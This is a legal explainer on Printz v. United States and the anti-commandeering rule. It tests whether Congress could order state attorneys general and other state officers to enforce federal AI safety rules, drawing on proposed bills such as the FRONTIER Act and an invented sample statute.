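# Printz v. United States and Federal Mandates That State Officers Enforce AI Rules

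## The constitutional rule and the federal AI laws it might limit

In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that Congress may not order state and local officers to carry out a federal regulatory program, in that case background checks on handgun buyers. The ruling matters when Congress decides who will enforce its rules for artificial intelligence. Federal agencies could do it, and so could the states, which already employ lawyers, inspectors and judges across the country. If Congress ordered the states to do the work, a state that objected would cite *Printz*.

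Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress may not order a state legislature to enact a federal regulatory program or order a state's executive officers to administer one. Lawyers call such an order commandeering. The Supreme Court derives the rule from the Tenth Amendment and from the structure of the Constitution as a whole.

No court has ruled on a federal law that makes states enforce duties on AI companies. The decisions on subjects such as guns, waste and gambling are settled law, but how they would apply to AI is inference. Most of the AI legislation in question is still a proposal.

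### Federal and state power over an AI company

Every federal law must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress. Article I lists most of these enumerated powers. The most important for AI is the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has mostly read it broadly since the late 1930s. It covers goods and services that cross state lines, the networks that carry them, and local economic activity that, added up nationwide, substantially affects interstate trade. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court held that the clause allowed Congress to ban marijuana that a patient grew at home for her own use.

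A company that trains a model in one state, runs it on servers in another and sells access everywhere is a much easier case under the Commerce Clause. Congress can therefore put duties directly on AI developers (companies that build or train a model) and private deployers (people or companies that use an AI system), without any state's help. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced models, is drafted with the clause in mind. Its definition of a "frontier developer" covers only entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

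Congress's commerce power has limits. In the 2012 case on the Affordable Care Act, five justices concluded that the Commerce Clause does not let Congress force people into a market they have stayed out of, but a developer with paying customers has already entered the market. The First Amendment may also limit what a law can make a company publish, whether federal or state officers enforce it.

States can pass laws without relying on a power listed in the Constitution. Under the Tenth Amendment, the powers the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states remain with the states or with the people. A state legislature can pass an AI safety law because it thinks the public needs one, as those in California, New York and Illinois have done.

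The result is dual sovereignty, in which the federal government and the states each govern the people directly, within their own powers. A developer in San Francisco is subject to both federal and California law. Each government has its own legislature, courts and prosecutors. California's attorney general does not work for the US attorney general, who cannot hire, fire or promote anyone in the state office. Californians elect the state attorney general and fund the office.

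Under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI, the Constitution and federal laws that conform to it are the supreme law of the land, and judges in every state must follow them even when state law conflicts. Valid federal law can therefore displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts also find preemption where a company could not obey both laws, where the state law would obstruct the federal one, or where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate.

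The FRONTIER Act would expressly preempt some state laws. According to a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules on how people deploy and use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what they buy. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of the laws the clause targets.

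Preemption and commandeering are easy to confuse because both involve the federal government overriding a state. Preemption stops a state from enforcing its own rule against a company, while commandeering requires the state to enforce a federal rule. The Supremacy Clause does not by itself settle whether Congress may commandeer states, because it makes federal laws supreme only if Congress had the power to pass them.

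### Why Congress might want state officers

States already have most of the institutions needed to police AI companies, and especially the businesses that use their products. State attorneys general sue companies for deceiving consumers. Licensing boards discipline doctors, who may now rely on diagnostic AI models. Insurance departments examine how insurers set prices and handle claims, and utility commissions decide who pays for the power lines that a new data center needs. State courts hear most American lawsuits.

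The federal office with the most direct expertise, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is small. It tests advanced models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It has no general power to police AI companies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, put CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, with $10 million from that year's appropriation and the rest borrowed from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

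According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million for fiscal year 2027. The increase would also support 34 new posts for AI work at NIST. The $27 million would roughly match the $26 million that IFP thinks a "limited" version of the center needs. IFP thinks a center able to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it would need $84 million. That figure covers hiring experts, testing models, writing standards and sharing findings, but not taking companies to court.

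Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and a sponsor of federal AI legislation, has openly argued for state help. She worked with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on the Great American AI Act, a draft that came before the FRONTIER Act and would have put CAISI in charge of its safety rules. In a question-and-answer paper on that draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) explained that state attorneys general would share enforcement "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure". The worry is partly about staff, but a federal agency can also fail because its leaders lose interest or it loses its budget. Enforcement by the fifty states provides some protection against such failures.

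It is easy to exaggerate the difference between state and federal capacity, because CAISI is only one part of the federal government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department and the Food and Drug Administration all have lawyers or examiners who deal with AI in their own fields. The states have officers and legal powers, but that is different from having expertise in frontier models. An insurance examiner knows how to demand an insurer's records, but probably could not judge whether a laboratory's test for bioweapons risk is any good. The case for state enforcement looks strongest for deployers, who are numerous and local, and weaker for the handful of companies at the frontier, which one well-funded federal office could plausibly watch by itself.

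### Federal AI law in December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on AI. As of August 3, the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people, including AI-made images, without their consent, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

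By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Many of those in Steptoe's list deal with a single harm or use. The DEFIANCE Act, which passed the Senate in January 2026, would let victims of sexually explicit digital forgeries sue the people who make or spread them. The KIDS Act, which passed the House in June, would, among other provisions, require chatbot providers to tell minors that they are talking to a machine. Other bills concern chip exports, election advertising, or a halt to building AI data centers.

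These bills differ over who would enforce them. The CHATBOT Act would forbid companies to pass off a chatbot as a licensed professional, and the Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act would restrict the use of surveillance data to set individual prices. The FTC and states could enforce both, and injured people could sue violators under a private right of action. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act also includes a private right of action.

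A smaller set of proposals would regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The Great American AI Act was released as a discussion draft around the same time as a new Illinois safety bill and a White House order on AI security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. Obernolte then introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

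The bill places heavier duties on larger developers. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together have revenues above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an independent audit every year. The largest companies would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed outside verifier. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, and the US attorney general or any state attorney general who had opted in could sue for them.

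Other drafts focused more on stopping dangerous models. A July House bill would authorize the federal government to shut down or restrict risky systems (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In the Senate, negotiators from both parties worked on a text that would have imposed a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

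The newest proposal takes the opposite approach to state law. On November 19, three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which covers safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models. They have not yet published the bill's text. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter rules.

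Bills that have not become law will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats won the November elections and will control the next Congress. They argue that the speed of AI development demands action, the Associated Press reported on December 4 (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*, 2026). Part of the industry also wants rules. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, wants the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026). In a November 19 letter, Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked his party's leaders for a plan on day one (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). His list included outside evaluation of models and clear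 rules to hold companies accountable, but it did not assign enforcement to anyone.

### The sample statute

Real bills run to many pages and change from month to month, so an invented one is easier to test against the cases. Call it the sample statute. Its first clause requires every large AI developer to publish a safety plan that explains how the company will find and control serious dangers in its models. That much resembles the FRONTIER Act, and it regulates private companies directly. The second clause provides for someone to check the plans, and here Congress could draw on the states in several ways:

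- **Order a state agency to check.** Each state's attorney general must review the plans of developers that do business in the state and take action against those that fall short.
- **Make the agency consider checking.** A state agency must hold a hearing on whether to review the plans, and must give reasons for its answer, but it may decline.
- **Open state courts to claims.** A person who suffers harm because a developer ignored its plan may sue under the federal statute, and state judges must hear the case.
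- **Demand reports.** State agencies must send federal officials information they hold, such as records of accidents involving AI systems.
- **Bind the state as a user of AI.** Anyone who runs a powerful AI system must follow certain safety rules, and that includes a state benefits office or a public university.
- **Invite or pay the state to help.** State attorneys general may enforce the statute if they wish, or Congress offers grants to states that agree to check the plans.

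Every version gives the developer the same duty to publish, but the versions differ in whom Congress addresses within the state, what it asks of them, and whether they can refuse.

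## What Printz v. United States decided

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Printz v. United States* (1997), sheriffs objected to a law much like the version of the sample statute that orders state officers to check safety plans. Congress had regulated private parties, in that case handgun buyers and sellers, and had required local police to do part of the enforcement.

### The Brady Act and the two sheriffs

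Since 1968, federal law has barred convicted felons, fugitives and several other groups from having guns. The Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act of 1993 required a background check before a handgun sale. Congress ordered the US attorney general to set up a national instant-check system by November 30, 1998. Until then, the Act required the "chief law enforcement officer" where the buyer lived, usually a sheriff or police chief, to do the checks.

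A buyer had to fill in a form with their name, address and date of birth, and swear that none of the legal bars to buying a gun applied to them. The dealer checked the buyer's identification, sent a copy of the form to the local chief, and in most cases waited five business days before handing over the gun. The dealer could hand it over sooner if the chief reported having no reason to think the sale was illegal.

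The chief had to accept the form and make "a reasonable effort" within the five days to find out whether the purchase would break the law, including by searching state, local and national records. If the chief found no violation, the chief had to destroy the form and any related records. If the chief told a dealer that a buyer was ineligible, the buyer could demand the reasons in writing. The Act did not require the chief to block an illegal sale, or even to tell the dealer about it.

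A state could spare its local chiefs this work by requiring a gun permit that involved a background check, or by running its own instant check. *Presale Handgun Checks, the Brady Interim Period, 1994-98* (Manson, Gilliard and Lauver, 1999), a bulletin from the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics, reports that 18 states had such a system and 32 did not when the interim provisions took effect in February 1994.

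Jay Printz, the sheriff of Ravalli County, Montana, and Richard Mack, the sheriff of Graham County, Arizona, sued separately. In each case a federal district court held that Congress could not compel the checks but left the rest of the Act standing, so local checks became voluntary. The Ninth Circuit appeals court reversed both rulings. Eight states filed a brief supporting the sheriffs at the Supreme Court. The Court ruled for the sheriffs on June 27, 1997, by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justices O'Connor, Kennedy and Thomas. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main dissent, joined by Justices Souter, Ginsburg and Breyer. Souter and Breyer also wrote separate dissents.

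Scalia acknowledged that no text in the Constitution addresses whether Congress may make state officers carry out federal law, so he looked for an answer in historical practice, the structure of the Constitution and the Court's precedents.

### What the founders did and expected

The first Congresses gave state courts a good deal of work, such as recording applications for citizenship and settling disputes between captains and crews over whether a ship was fit to sail. Scalia thought these laws showed at most that Congress could give judicial work to state judges, whom the Supremacy Clause expressly binds to federal law. He found only one early law that gave orders to state executive officers. It required them to return fugitives to the state they had fled, a duty that the Constitution itself puts on the states.

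Scalia also cited two occasions when the federal government needed state help and asked for it rather than ordering it. In September 1789 the new government had nowhere to hold its prisoners, so Congress recommended that state legislatures pass laws telling their jailers to take them, and offered 50 cents a month per prisoner. When Georgia refused, Congress allowed federal marshals to rent temporary jails in any state that did not cooperate. In the First World War, Congress authorized President Wilson to use state officers to run the draft, but Wilson asked the governors for their consent and obtained it. Scalia reasoned that if Congress had thought it could give orders, it would have done so at some point in almost two centuries. He admitted that the history was "not conclusive".

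Stevens thought this silence proved very little. Congress might have requested help instead of ordering it because requests worked, and the majority could not name any member who had voiced constitutional doubts about ordering jailers to help. He also disputed the majority's distinction between state courts and state executives. In the 1790s state judges and their clerks registered immigrants and sent experts to inspect ships, which is the kind of work agencies do now. Scalia answered that a judge who hears from experts and then rules on whether a ship is seaworthy is still judging, and that the clerks' paperwork was incidental to the courts' decisions on citizenship.

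The sharpest historical dispute was over *The Federalist*, the essays Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the Constitution. In No. 27, Hamilton predicted that state legislatures, courts and magistrates would be incorporated into the national government's operations and "rendered auxiliary to the enforcement of its laws". Souter found the case closer than he had expected, and he decided it on the basis of this passage. Hamilton traced the duty to the oath state officers swear to support the Constitution. Souter took this to mean that they would have to help whether or not they or their states wanted to.

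Scalia rejected this reading for two reasons. If the duty came from the oath alone, state officers would have to enforce every federal law even when Congress had not asked them to, which nobody believes. Hamilton's sentence also included state legislatures, and the Court had already held that Congress cannot tell legislatures what to enact. Scalia concluded that Hamilton meant only that state officials must not obstruct federal law. Souter replied that nobody would call a person an "auxiliary" merely for not obstructing it. He explained the mention of legislatures by distinguishing their role from that of executive officers. Legislators decide what the law should be, so ordering them to decide a certain way damages their office, whereas executive officers already have the job of carrying out laws that somebody else has written.

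Finally, Scalia answered that Hamilton was the most nationalist of the founders, so his view alone deserved little weight. Campbell (2013) argues in *Commandeering and Constitutional Change* that this gets the politics of the period backward.

Legal historians were already debating the question before *Printz*. As Campbell describes the debate, Saikrishna Prakash's *Field Office Federalism* (1993) found that the founders accepted federal orders to state executive officers and judges, though not to legislatures. Evan Caminker's *State Sovereignty and Subordinacy* (1995) likewise found that they expected state executives to help enforce federal law. Michael Collins disagreed in *Article III Cases, State Court Duties, and the Madisonian Compromise* (1995), arguing that Hamilton and Madison meant to use state officers only with the states' permission. Collins relied partly on the silence of the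 Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution because they feared central power. He reasoned that they would surely have protested if they had thought Congress could give orders to state officers.

Campbell argues instead that they were silent because many Anti-Federalists wanted Congress to have this power. In the 1780s most politicians agreed that the national government needed a tax on imports to repay its war debts, but they disagreed about who should collect it. Hamilton wanted federal collectors, partly because officers paid by Congress would build support for it in every state. His opponents remembered British customs officers and wanted collectors who answered to the states. Rhode Island rejected the first plan, and New York attached conditions to the second that Congress could not accept. Control over the collectors was a central objection in both states.

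On this account, Hamilton's promise in Federalist No. 27 was a concession to people who feared federal power. After ratification, Anti-Federalists in the First Congress urged their colleagues to use state officers and insisted that those officers would have a legal duty to do the work. Federalists mostly preferred to create federal jobs, and they were the first to question whether Congress could compel state officers.

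Campbell's account seriously weakens Scalia's treatment of Hamilton as a lone extremist, but some of the evidence is indirect. For example, Campbell infers a good deal from a debate over whether Congress could call out a sheriff's posse, and concedes that the exchange is not decisive. Views also shifted quickly, and by the early 1800s the power was in serious dispute. Campbell therefore concludes only that history suggests orders to state executives and judges "should not be categorically unconstitutional". Even if that is right, it would not by itself undo *Printz*, because Scalia did not rest the decision mainly on history.

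### Dual sovereignty and the President

Before the Constitution, under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could demand money and soldiers from the states but could not tax or govern people directly, and the states often ignored its demands. Scalia argued that the Framers learned from this that governing through the states was ineffective and caused conflict, so they gave Congress power over individuals instead of states. He also found support in the constitutional provisions that protect a state's territory from being merged or divided without its consent and give the states a vote on amendments.

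Stevens drew the opposite lesson from the same events. He argued that the old government had failed because it was too weak, so the Framers added a power over individuals to the powers it already had. He thought it would be strange if a change meant to strengthen the national government had given sheriffs a new immunity from its laws. The majority replied that the Framers copied many of the old Congress's powers almost word for word into the new Constitution, and would have included the power to command state officers if they had wanted to keep it.

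Scalia also thought the division protected liberty. Madison hoped the state and federal governments would keep each other in check. A federal government that could draft the police of all fifty states "at no cost to itself" would be far harder to check.

The structural argument also concerns the President, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" and does so through federal officers. The Brady Act gave this work to thousands of local chiefs whom the President could not appoint or fire. If Congress could do that whenever it liked, Scalia wrote, it could enforce its laws without the President.

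Stevens pointed out that the President also lacks control when states agree to run federal programs, which the Court allows. Scalia answered that Congress is less able to use voluntary programs to bypass the President, because states may decline. Their right to decline reduces the problem but does not remove it. State attorneys general who opted in to enforce the FRONTIER Act would not answer to the President either, even though their participation would not be commandeering under *Printz*.

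The dissenters' best textual argument was the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws needed to carry out its other powers. Congress can regulate handgun sales under the Commerce Clause, and using local police for a few years seemed a sensible way to do so. Stevens thought the Tenth Amendment was no obstacle, because Congress was using powers it had been given. Scalia replied that a law must also be "proper", and that a law which violates state sovereignty is not. Stevens called this circular, and the reply does work only if the majority's other arguments show that state sovereignty includes a right to refuse federal orders.

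### New York v. United States and the "take title" provision

Scalia said that the Court's precedents supported him "most conclusively", and the most important was *New York v. United States* (1992). That case was about low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated clothing and tools from hospitals and power plants. In the 1980s only three states had disposal sites, and they did not want to take the whole country's waste forever. In 1985 Congress passed a law making each state responsible for the waste produced inside its borders.

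The law put pressure on the states in three ways. States that met a series of deadlines received part of the surcharges on waste shipments. States that missed the deadlines could face higher charges and eventually lose access to the existing disposal sites. Under the "take title" provision, a state that had not arranged for disposal by 1996 had to take ownership of the waste if its producers asked. If it did not, it had to pay for any harm the producers suffered as a result.

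The Court upheld the surcharges and the limits on access, but struck down the take-title provision. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the provision made states choose between regulating waste the way Congress wanted and taking over the producers' waste and liabilities. Congress had no power to impose either requirement alone, so it could not make a state choose between them. She concluded that the federal government "may not compel the States to enact or administer a ...".

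O'Connor was also concerned about accountability. Voters know whom to blame when Congress bans something itself, but if it makes a state do so, the state's officials take the criticism for a decision they did not make. New York's officials had supported the 1985 law, but O'Connor held that their support did not make it constitutional. The Constitution divides power to protect citizens, so state officials cannot waive the limits this creates.

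Stevens did not think this settled the Brady Act case. He argued that the 1992 decision was about forcing a state to make policy, which is close to forcing it to pass a law. The words "or administer" went beyond what the Court had needed to decide, so later courts did not have to follow them. Souter had joined the 1992 opinion and still agreed with it about legislatures, but he now thought its language on administration had gone too far. Their view of how much *New York* had decided was reasonable, but it makes little difference today because the majority in *Printz* adopted the same sentence as its holding and applied it to executive officers.

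The dissenters also relied on *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), which upheld a federal law requiring state utility commissions to consider federal energy standards. Scalia wrote that the case was different because those states could have stopped regulating the field.

### Why the government's defenses failed

The government's lawyers argued that the Brady Act differed from the waste law because it did not require anyone to make policy. Congress had decided who could buy a gun, and the chiefs only had to look up names, which lawyers call a ministerial task.

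Scalia doubted that even this task was free of policy, because a chief had to decide what counted as "a reasonable effort". The Act permitted one chief to limit each check to half an hour and never take an officer off a felony investigation to do it, and another to spend much longer. Scalia did not think courts could draw a reliable line between some policymaking and too much. He added that if the task really left the chief no choices, the intrusion would be worse, because it would turn state officers into what an earlier judge had called "puppets of a ventriloquist Congress".

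The government also argued that simple tasks do not confuse voters about who is responsible. Scalia disagreed, because members of Congress could take credit for reducing gun crime while counties paid for the checks, and a buyer whom a chief wrongly rejected would blame the chief even if the mistake was in a federal database. Stevens thought Scalia underestimated voters and especially sheriffs. Printz and Mack had both denounced the Act in public, and Mack had written a book about it. Most local officials are less outspoken, but Stevens was probably right that an elected officer who dislikes a federal order has a strong reason to tell people where it came from.

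Stevens also argued, though the government had not pressed the point, that the waste case was different because the waste law gave orders to states, whereas the Brady Act gave them to individual officers. Scalia replied that the Act controlled these people only as officers, making them search state records using powers they had only because of their jobs. He reasoned that if Congress could not command a state but could command everyone who worked for it, the rule in *New York* would mean nothing.

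Printz and Mack were county officials, and Stevens noted that counties do not share the states' constitutional immunity from lawsuits. Scalia held that this difference matters only for lawsuits. The anti-commandeering rule therefore protects county and city officers as well as state officers. Congress could not avoid the rule by ordering a city's consumer protection office, rather than a state agency, to enforce an AI law.

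### Why the Court refused to balance

Finally, the government argued that the benefits of the checks outweighed the burden on local police, because gun violence was a serious problem, local police were best placed to do the checks, and the burden was small and would end in 1998. Stevens cited a federal estimate that the checks had stopped about 6,600 sales a month to potentially dangerous people between 1994 and 1996.

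Even assuming all of this was true, Scalia thought it irrelevant. Courts might weigh burdens, he wrote, when a general law happens to apply to a state along with everyone else. But the whole purpose of the Brady Act's interim provisions was to direct state executive officers. That offended the principle of separate sovereignty, and no benefit could make up for it. He compared the rule to the separation of powers among the President, Congress and the courts, where the Supreme Court also refuses to ask whether a violation was worthwhile. He quoted O'Connor's 1992 opinion that the Constitution "protects us from our own best intentions" by making it hard to concentrate power in a crisis.

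This part of *Printz* matters most for a law about dangerous technology. Under the majority's reasoning, an order to state officers would still be unconstitutional even if the law's supporters proved that the danger was extreme or that the order would take only a few hours a year.

Stevens thought a rule this rigid could be dangerous in an emergency. He mentioned air raid wardens, a military draft, mass vaccination during an epidemic and the threat of international terrorism. In each case the country might need local officers before it could get federal ones into place. The majority did not answer these examples one by one. States usually help in an emergency, as the governors did when Wilson asked them, which makes the problem smaller in practice but does not solve it when a state refuses.

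He also argued that the states could rely on Congress to protect them and did not need the Court to do so. Its members are elected by voters in each state, so they have good reason to care about burdens on their own state's government. In 1995 Congress had passed the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, which lets any member object to a bill that would cost state and local governments more than $50 million without paying for it. Congress must then vote openly on whether to proceed. In the law's first year, the Congressional Budget Office found five bills over the limit. One failed, Congress softened three, and the fifth was an increase in the minimum wage. This is decent evidence that the procedure slows Congress down, though a determined majority can still vote to override the objection.

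Stevens and Breyer worried that a rule meant to protect the states would end up harming them. If Congress cannot use state officers, it has to hire its own, which could create "vast national bureaucracies" of the kind the Anti-Federalists had feared. Breyer added that Switzerland, Germany and the European Union have their member governments carry out many central laws, in part because they think this leaves those governments more independent. Scalia answered that foreign examples are useful for writing a constitution but not for interpreting one, and that the Framers had studied federations of this sort and rejected them.

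Breyer acknowledged that differences between the systems might matter, and at least one does. Germany's state governments vote on federal laws through the Bundesrat, the upper chamber of its legislature, and the governments of EU countries vote on EU laws in the Council. These governments help write many of the laws they later have to enforce. American state governments have no vote in Congress. State legislatures used to choose US senators, but voters have elected them directly since 1913.

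Roderick Hills, a law professor, defended the result on practical grounds in *The Political Economy of Cooperative Federalism* (1998), though he was not persuaded by the theory of dual sovereignty. He argued that the federal government should have to bargain for state help because bargaining works. The federal government can offer money, and a state that is free to refuse can hold out for a fair price. If Congress could take the help without bargaining, it would tend to treat state employees as free labor and would have little reason to ask whether a task was worth its cost to the states.

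Souter, who dissented, thought Congress could compel the sheriffs to do the background checks but might have to pay them, and he would have sent the case back to the lower courts to consider their costs. Scalia thought judges would then have to decide what a sheriff's time is worth. Under Hills's approach, the state and the federal government agree on the price, so judges don't have to set it. But some states may refuse any reasonable offer, and then the federal government has to do the work itself or leave it undone.

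### What the Court left open

The Court struck down the duty to carry out background checks, and with it the duty to accept the forms, but not the duties to give reasons and destroy records. Those remaining duties had no effect on Printz and Mack, because a chief who never ran a check had no reasons to give and no records to destroy. They could still apply to a chief who volunteered to run checks.

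The justices also declined to say whether gun dealers still had to send in the forms and wait five days if the local chief had stopped doing checks, because no dealer or buyer was a party to the case. They did not rule on federal laws that only require state officers to report information, and they noted that many other duties on states are conditions attached to federal grants.

Justice Thomas joined the majority and wrote a concurrence that no other justice joined. He doubted that the Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate gun sales within a single state, and he suggested that the Second Amendment might also prevent it from doing so. Because the Brady Act rested on the Commerce Clause, the Court did not need to decide whether Congress could give direct orders to state officers under a different power, such as its war powers.

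### Background checks after the ruling

After the decision, most local chiefs in the states that still followed the federal procedure kept doing background checks voluntarily, although some smaller agencies stopped, Manson and colleagues reported. Nationally, checks led to about 69,000 rejections in 1997 and about 70,000 in the first eleven months of 1998. These are estimates from a survey that many police agencies did not answer, and agencies that stopped checking also stopped sending data. The bureau adjusted its figures for the agencies that had dropped out.

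The ruling had a small effect partly because it reached only part of the country. Of the 32 states originally under the federal procedure, nine had set up their own systems by the end of 1996, leaving 23. Those 23 states accounted for about 891,000 of the 2.4 million handgun applications in the first eleven months of 1998, or 37%. Everywhere else, officers were checking buyers because state law required it.

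During the interim period, from March 1994 to November 1998, officers processed about 12.7 million applications and rejected about 312,000, or 2.4%. The total includes states that were acting under their own laws, though people often credit the Brady Act with all of the rejections. The original 32 states, including the nine that switched, had about 7.2 million applications and 203,000 rejections. About two-thirds of all rejections were for a felony conviction or indictment.

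This experience gives some support to Hills, since most of the help continued after Congress could no longer require it. But police already had the criminal records, and keeping guns away from felons was part of their ordinary work. A state office that had never examined an AI developer's safety plan would have to find new staff and learn a new subject, so it might be quicker to decline.

The national system opened on schedule on November 30, 1998, and extended the checks to rifles and shotguns. Congress did not order the states to take part. Each state could run all the checks itself, run only those for handguns, or leave them all to the FBI. At the start, 27 states chose to run handgun checks, and 16 of those also ran checks for rifles and shotguns. In the first month the FBI carried out 506,554 checks and the states 386,286, about 43% of the total. Between 1995 and 1998 the Justice Department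 had given the states more than $200 million to improve their criminal records and connect them to the new system.

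## Federal orders to state agencies to police AI companies

Suppose Congress writes the enforcement clause of the sample statute this way: "Each state attorney general shall review every large developer's safety plan within 30 days." An attorney general who finds a plan inadequate must take action against the company. A court would almost certainly strike down the clause because it so closely resembles the background-check requirement in *Printz*.

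### Why the order fails

In the clause, Congress addresses its order to the state attorney general by title. The attorney general would carry it out with state lawyers and the powers of the office, so under *Printz* it is an order to the state. The same would be true if Congress addressed the order to a deputy or a staff lawyer.

An attorney general who must judge whether a company has met a federal duty, and act if it has not, is governing private parties and administering a federal regulatory program. The task also takes more judgment than the Brady Act required of sheriffs, who looked for things like a felony conviction in a database. A lawyer reading a safety plan has to decide how much testing for bioweapons risk is enough. The clause does not define "review", so one office might check that the plan has all the required parts, and another might hire experts to challenge its contents.

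The states have not agreed to any of this, and "shall" gives them no way to decline. Congress could add a way to opt out, but it would have to let a state leave the whole job to federal officials. The Brady Act excused local police in states that ran their own background checks, and the Court struck down the duty anyway. If the sample statute excused attorneys general only in states that had passed their own safety-plan law, each state would have to choose between administering a federal program and enacting one. *New York v. United States* bars Congress from forcing that kind of choice on states.

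The sample statute is based on the Commerce Clause, as the Brady Act and the radioactive waste law were. In *Printz*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated Justice O'Connor's 1992 explanation that the clause lets Congress regulate interstate commerce directly, but not regulate how state governments regulate that commerce. An order based on another constitutional power would need a separate analysis.

### Attempts to save it

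Reviewing the companies' plans might be little work for a state. If ten companies counted as large developers and each published one plan a year, an attorney general would have ten documents to read. The light workload would not matter under *Printz*, because courts applying it do not weigh the burden. The small number of plans is a better argument for federal review, since a single federal office could read each plan once, while fifty state offices would produce 500 reviews of the same ten plans.

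Congress would not avoid *Printz* by supplying software to reduce the state's work further. Suppose a federal agency builds an AI tool that compares each plan with the statute and lists what is missing, and the state attorney general only has to run it and send the company the result. The state office would exercise almost no judgment, but *Printz* covers purely ministerial tasks too. A developer that received a wrong result from the federal tool would also complain to the attorney general whose name was on the letter, much as a wrongly rejected gun buyer would have blamed the local chief. And if the software did all the work, a federal employee could run it. The state would add only its authority, which Congress cannot take without the state's consent.

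Reimbursing the states would not make such an order constitutional either. Scalia wrote that even when states do not have to absorb the cost of a federal program, they still take the blame for its burdens and defects. In a short concurrence, O'Connor wrote that Congress could continue the background checks "on a contractual basis" with the states, as it does in other federal programs. Congress can therefore pay states to enforce federal rules only if they agree to do so.

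National urgency is the hardest of these arguments to dismiss, because the danger could be real. But even if a newly released model were helping strangers break into hospital computers, and CAISI, the federal testing center, lacked the staff to examine every similar system, Congress could not order state attorneys general to help. O'Connor observed in 1992 that no member of the Court had ever suggested that a strong federal interest would let Congress command a state to enact regulation, and *Printz* applied an equally absolute rule to state executive officers. Congress could order the developer to withdraw the model, send in staff from other federal agencies, and ask the states for help. Those measures would probably be enough against a handful of companies, but less adequate if thousands of local businesses were already running the model and some states refused to cooperate.

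### Other state officers

Printz and Mack were county sheriffs, so a federal order telling a county police force to inspect data centers would fail for the same reason as the one they challenged.

Congress can ask a state insurance commissioner to check whether an insurer's pricing model complies with a federal AI rule, but it cannot order the check, even if the commissioner already examines the insurer under state law. The sheriffs in Printz were already used to searching criminal records when Congress assigned them the Brady Act checks, and the Court still struck down the mandate. A commissioner who is used to the work may be more willing to take it on voluntarily.

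Licensing boards are more complicated because many of them both investigate professionals and hold hearings to decide, much as a judge would, whether someone has broken the rules. In a footnote to *Printz*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Congress may require state officers who conduct such hearings to take account of federal law. Suppose a medical board tries to discipline a doctor for relying on a diagnostic model, and the doctor replies that a federal statute protects that use. Congress could require the board to apply the statute in deciding the case, but it could not order the board's investigators to visit clinics and test the models.

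A federal order requiring public universities to lend their computer scientists to the review of safety plans would probably fail, even if those scientists were much better qualified for the work than anyone in the state attorney general's office. The federal government would have a slightly better argument than it had in *Printz*, because professors do not exercise the kind of public authority that sheriffs do, but it would still be directing a state institution to help run a federal program. A law that put the same duty on every university with a large AI laboratory, public or private, would be harder to challenge, because the Court treats evenhanded laws differently.

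### Orders from an agency or the President

Congress might let a federal agency give the orders. The sample statute could require the Commerce Department to arrange for adequate review of safety plans, and the department could then issue a regulation assigning the reviews to the states.

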